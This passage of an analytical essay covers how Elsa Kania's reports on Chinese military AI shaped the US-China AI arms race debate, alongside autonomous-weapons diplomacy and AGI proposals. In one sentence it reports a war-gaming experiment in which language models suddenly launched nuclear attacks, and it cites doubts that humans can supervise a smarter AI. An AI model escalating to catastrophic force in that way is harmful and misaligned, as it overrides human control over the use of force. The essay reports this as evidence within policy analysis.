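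Kania had cited Hu Xiaofeng in her testimony to the congressional commission for the view that AlphaGo was a turning point. In January 2025 he and Rong Ming, a colleague at the National Defense University, published a full-page article in PLA Daily on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. They expected AGI to disrupt ideas about war far more than mechanization or informatization had. They also thought it could make war more likely, because striking first would be the best defense if AGI favored the attacker, and because accurate predictions could make leaders overconfident.

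They wrote that AGI loses much of its value as a deterrent if humans keep the authority to fire, but that giving AGI this authority lets machines decide who lives and dies. They cited an American war-gaming experiment in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks, and they doubted that people could supervise something more intelligent than themselves. They concluded that AI must stay under human control, but did not say that a person must approve each shot. They said that whether to keep humans in the loop needs deep thought.

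The article does not seem to have started a debate. Rong and Hu had objected to treating AI as something that merely "enables" existing forces, yet PLA Daily printed an article on that subject in November 2026, *浅析AI赋能机理* ("a brief analysis of how AI enables").

China's diplomats have taken positions on autonomous weapons that sound strict but exclude very little. At United Nations talks in April 2018, China supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined them as weapons that, among other things, operate without any human intervention from start to finish and cannot be switched off. Few armies would want such a weapon. In an entry Kania quotes, the PLA's official dictionary defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" far more broadly, as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. A weapon that fits this definition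 could fall outside the proposed ban just because it can be switched off. In 2022 China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones, which again left room for most of what the PLA might want to build.

China made its clearest commitment in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement has no means of verification and does not cover AI that might warn of an attack or recommend a response. China gave up little by agreeing to it, because the leadership already controls its nuclear forces tightly, but this is the only point on which Beijing has directly answered Kania's question about human control.

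American practice differs less from China's than the essay's question implied. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not mean that a human must approve every shot. Kania noted in 2017 that air and missile defenses were already highly automated. The American military has also gone further than China's in using AI in war. It used AI to help plan its 2026 air campaign against Iran, while China has had no comparable war that would show what its commanders would delegate to AI.

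## How did the essay and its author affect the American debate about an AI arms race?

The Lawfare essay itself had little visible effect on the American debate. Kania's influence came mainly from *Battlefield Singularity*, the report she published that November, and from her interviews and testimony. Even that influence is hard to measure, because former Pentagon officials were giving similar warnings about China at the same time.

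### Battlefield Singularity

Kania published the report on 28 November 2017 with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank where she was an adjunct fellow. None of the report's 335 endnotes cites her June essay in Lawfare. One note lists the earlier writings that informed the report: her February testimony, both articles in The National Interest and the version of the essay in The Strategy Bridge. Other notes cite two of her later Lawfare articles. She probably left out the Lawfare essay because the Strategy Bridge version was fuller.

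Kania kept the line about the game and strengthened it. She wrote in June that the game had "influenced" the PLA's thinking, and changed this to "deeply informed" in November. But in November the line comes just after a passage on how closely the PLA had studied the Third Offset, so readers see both causes together.

The essay does not include the report's main argument. Kania wrote in the report that since the 1990s the PLA had concentrated on "trump card" weapons, which target weak points in American forces. A weaker side that cannot match an aircraft carrier, for example, builds missiles that might sink one. Kania thought AI could let the PLA move beyond this approach and compete with the United States in inventing new ways to fight.

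She supports this with a comparison to the late Cold War. The United States was then ahead in precision weapons and information technology, but Soviet theorists saw first what these made possible. They described a "reconnaissance-strike complex", in which sensors and long-range weapons work as one system. China, in her view, had both the theorists and the technology. But the Soviet Union got little benefit from having the idea first, which makes the comparison less alarming. The CNA survey also later found that Chinese writers on intelligent warfare had not agreed on what it was.

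Kania also compared how the two militaries were adopting AI. The Pentagon was applying it to a few urgent jobs. Its Project Maven, for example, was meant to have software analyzing drone video in a war zone by the end of 2017. The PLA seemed to want AI throughout its forces, which she thought might produce waste and duplication but also useful experiments.

Kania was less consistent about how strong China already was. She wrote that it still lagged in cutting-edge research, and cited LinkedIn figures showing 850,000 people in AI jobs in the United States and 50,000 in China. In the summary, she told the American military to recognize the PLA as a "true peer competitor", but in the introduction she wrote only that it was "on track to become" one, so people who read only the summary got the stronger claim.

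Kania's recommendations were fairly moderate. She wanted more public money for basic research and objected to a proposal to cut the National Science Foundation's budget for intelligent systems by 10%, to $175 million. To attract talent, she suggested more scholarships and short government postings for AI experts.

Kania supported closer review of Chinese investment, which had totaled $19 billion across 641 American technology deals between 2012 and mid-2017. She also suggested restricting exports of specialized machine-learning chips. But she thought it would be difficult or impossible to stop knowledge and people from crossing borders, and she wanted cooperation on AI safety to continue. The US government has since restricted chips much more than she suggested, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on Chinese companies' remote use of them. Her suggestion about chip exports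 took up only one sentence of the report, so crediting her with the policy would overstate her influence.

Her last proposals concerned strategic stability. She asked the Pentagon to study how military AI might cause accidents or escalation, to test systems thoroughly before using them, and to consider "circuit breakers" to stop a system that went wrong. She thought a ban on autonomous weapons was unrealistic and preferred unofficial talks with Chinese experts about dangers that both sides wanted to avoid.

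### Who took notice

The clearest outside response to the essay itself came from the American Go Association, whose news site summarized it in one sentence in July 2017.

On 14 December 2017, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, interviewed Kania about her report on *The Cyberlaw Podcast* (Baker 2017). Lawfare posted the episode under the title "Did AlphaGo Launch an Arms Race With China?" Baker introduced the report as being about "China's plan for military uses of artificial intelligence", which AlphaGo seemed to have accelerated. Both the title and the introduction suggested a larger effect than Kania had claimed. She had argued that AlphaGo influenced some PLA officers' thinking, and had written that the PLA did not appear to have a formal strategy for AI.

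Press coverage shows how hard it is to isolate her effect. The day after her report came out, O'Connor (2017) covered a different study in Newsweek, under the headline *U.S. Is Losing to Russia and China in War for Artificial Intelligence*. That study was by the data company Govini and Robert Work, who had been deputy secretary of defense until that summer. CNAS lists the article as featuring Kania, but the headline was about Work's study, in which he and Govini urged the American military to "lead the coming revolution, or fall victim to it". Work had promoted the Third Offset in office and had co-written a CNAS report on robotic warfare in January 2014, so he was worried about the subject long before Kania wrote about it.

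CNAS also lists her under a March 2018 Wall Street Journal article, *The New Arms Race in AI*. Barnes and Chin (2018) trace the rivalry to 2014, when estimates of China's military investments alarmed Pentagon planners. That was two years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol.

Kania also reached the government more directly. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for members of Congress, cited *Battlefield Singularity* in its report on AI and national security. She was one of about twenty contributors to *AI, China, Russia, and the Global Order* (Ahmed, Bajema and colleagues, 2018), a volume for a Pentagon program that gathers outside expertise for military planners. In June 2019 she testified again to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission.

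That November the Commission warned in its annual report that Chinese work on AI could "provide an asymmetrical advantage in warfare", as TechNode (2019) reported. The Commission also noted China's weakness in chips and shortage of talent. Kania had twice told the Commission about the military side of Chinese AI by then, so she very likely contributed to its view. But the Commission hears many witnesses, and "asymmetrical" was a common defense term.

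### How the two militaries read each other

The United States and China were reacting to each other well before anyone translated Chen Hanghui's work. In August 2014, Xi urged the PLA to innovate and to close the gap with the United States as fast as possible. Meanwhile, Barnes and Chin write, Pentagon planners were looking for technologies that would give the United States a new edge over China. The Pentagon announced the Third Offset that November.

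Work explained the Third Offset strategy to allies in a speech on 28 January 2015. Exactly a year later, PLA Daily printed Pang Hongliang's article on the intelligentization revolution, which Kania cites as a Chinese study of the strategy. In June 2016 the newspaper carried an article on how to "change paradigms" in defense technology, using a Chinese phrase that literally means "overtaking on a bend." The idea was that China should take a different path to pass the United States, because following the same one would keep China behind.

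American analysts then reported on these writings in the United States. In October 2016 Peter Wood described Chinese views of the Third Offset in China Brief, a newsletter on Chinese affairs, and Kania discussed them in her testimony four months later.

The last step, in which American officials use the translations to justify new programs, is the hardest to document. The Commission's warning of November 2019 comes closest to showing it, but although the warning followed Kania's testimony, it may not have depended on it. Officials also had their own reasons for concern. Kania quotes Work's prediction that authoritarian regimes, believing that "people are weaknesses in the machine", would drift toward full automation. This was a theory about dictatorships that he could have held without reading Chinese military journals. Kania was more doubtful, because she had read PLA authors who wanted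 humans and machines to work together.

Some of the Chinese military ideas that reached Washington had originated in the United States, and Americans reading Chinese articles could easily mistake them for Chinese plans. According to Kania, PLA authors had largely adapted their terms for cooperation between humans and machines from American writings, and were adopting the distinction between humans "in the loop" and "on the loop". They had studied the American command program Deep Green so closely that an academic at the PLA's National Defense University asked her about it.

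### Does reporting these writings warn or inflame?

Reporting on Chinese military writings can both inform American planners and mislead them, and the balance depends largely on which writings get reported and how much of the context is included. The PLA really was interested in AI for command, and the Pentagon would have planned badly if it had ignored this. But Kania titled her report after the idea of a "battlefield singularity", which is more striking than the fact that most Chinese writers wanted people to stay in command. The report also includes Chen's milder view that humans would supervise and keep the final authority, which people who knew only the title would not have guessed.

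Chinese institutions also write for foreign readers. Kania points out that China Daily's August 2016 article on a new generation of flexible, AI-guided missiles was in English, which suggested that it was meant for a Western audience. An analyst who reports such an article as evidence of Chinese capability may be passing on the message its publisher wanted to send.

Chinese warnings against an arms race reach American readers the same way, though they get less attention. CNAS (2019) reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an influential government think tank, had urged Beijing in September 2018 to "avoid Artificial Intelligence arms races among countries". This shows that some people close to the Chinese government shared the American worry. It is weak evidence of the PLA's views, because the think tank does not speak for the PLA. A country that is behind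 also has an obvious interest in discouraging a race.

### Is it an arms race?

Scholars usually reserve the term "arms race" for two states that build up weapons unusually fast because each fears the other. The academics James Johnson and Graham Allison are among those who argue that it applies to AI. The mutual fear is clear, since the American and Chinese militaries each followed the other's plans and worried about falling behind, and the PLA spoke of a possible "technological surprise attack" by the United States. Allison, who is known for his work on wars between rising and ruling powers, regards China as a full competitor in both commercial and military AI.

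There is less evidence of an unusually fast buildup. Paul Scharre, who directed the CNAS program that published Kania's report, argued in a 2021 article, "Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory", that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. Later data support his argument, since the PLA's published AI contracts for 2023 and 2024 were worth only a tiny part of its budget. Classified contracts could raise the total, but they would have to be enormous to make AI a large share of Chinese military spending.

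Scharre's better-known objection does not depend on the definition. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argues that the main danger is that countries will rush unsafe systems into use because they believe they are in a race. For example, if the Pentagon heard that China would have an autonomous drone swarm next year, it might cut six months of testing from its own. If the American swarm then attacked the wrong target, the harm would be real even if the Chinese swarm had never existed.

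Allison could reply that falling behind is also dangerous, and that a military can lose a war by being too careful. Both points are true, but they support funding AI more than they support skipping tests.

Scharre's own emphasis had changed since he wrote the preface to *Battlefield Singularity*. There he quoted Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world" as a sign that other countries had noticed the technology's importance, and he recommended the report to people who wanted to maintain America's strategic advantage. Seventeen months later he opened *Killer Apps* with the same remark, but used it to introduce a way of thinking that he considered mistaken and dangerous.

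Kania's position was close to his. Her March 2017 article in The National Interest was headlined "The Next U.S.-China Arms Race: Artificial Intelligence?", though an editor may have written that, and it was phrased as a question. In the November report, she wrote that competition "could result in" an arms race. In April 2018 she objected to the phrase in a Defense One article called "The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race". AI has far more uses than any weapon, and she thought the phrase was too simple for a competition that was also economic and scientific, but she never denied that the military competition was real.

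Her own vocabulary worked against her objection. *Battlefield Singularity* is full of talk of overtaking, leapfrogging and seizing the "commanding heights". Much of this language is quotation from Chinese sources, which she could hardly have reported on without it. But after forty pages of it, a reader will probably think of a race, whatever she prefers to call it.

### The race to AGI

In November 2024 the Commission, which had twice heard Kania, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Her work gives little support to this proposal. She had stated in *Battlefield Singularity* that she used "AI" to mean narrow systems built for particular tasks. Her evidence concerned drones, war games and command software, so other evidence was needed to establish whether China was trying to build AGI.

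Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, replied in June 2025 that claims of a race with China went beyond the evidence, but he admitted that he could not tell what was happening in China's defense sector. That is a serious gap, because supporters of an American military program would fear a secret Chinese one.

The 2026 study of PLA requests for proposals fills a small part of this gap. The small, hurried projects it describes look very little like a Manhattan Project. But researchers would not expect to find a secret AGI program in public procurement notices, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's caveat still applies.

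Chinese officers were at least thinking about AGI. Two months after the Commission's recommendation, PLA Daily published an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng on the dangers of AGI. They used American research to argue for caution, but there is no evidence that they were responding to the Commission.

Chinese analysts could also easily mistake the Commission's proposal for American policy. The Commission advises Congress and cannot fund a program or order the Pentagon to start one. An American who takes a signed article in PLA Daily for a Chinese war plan would be making the same mistake.
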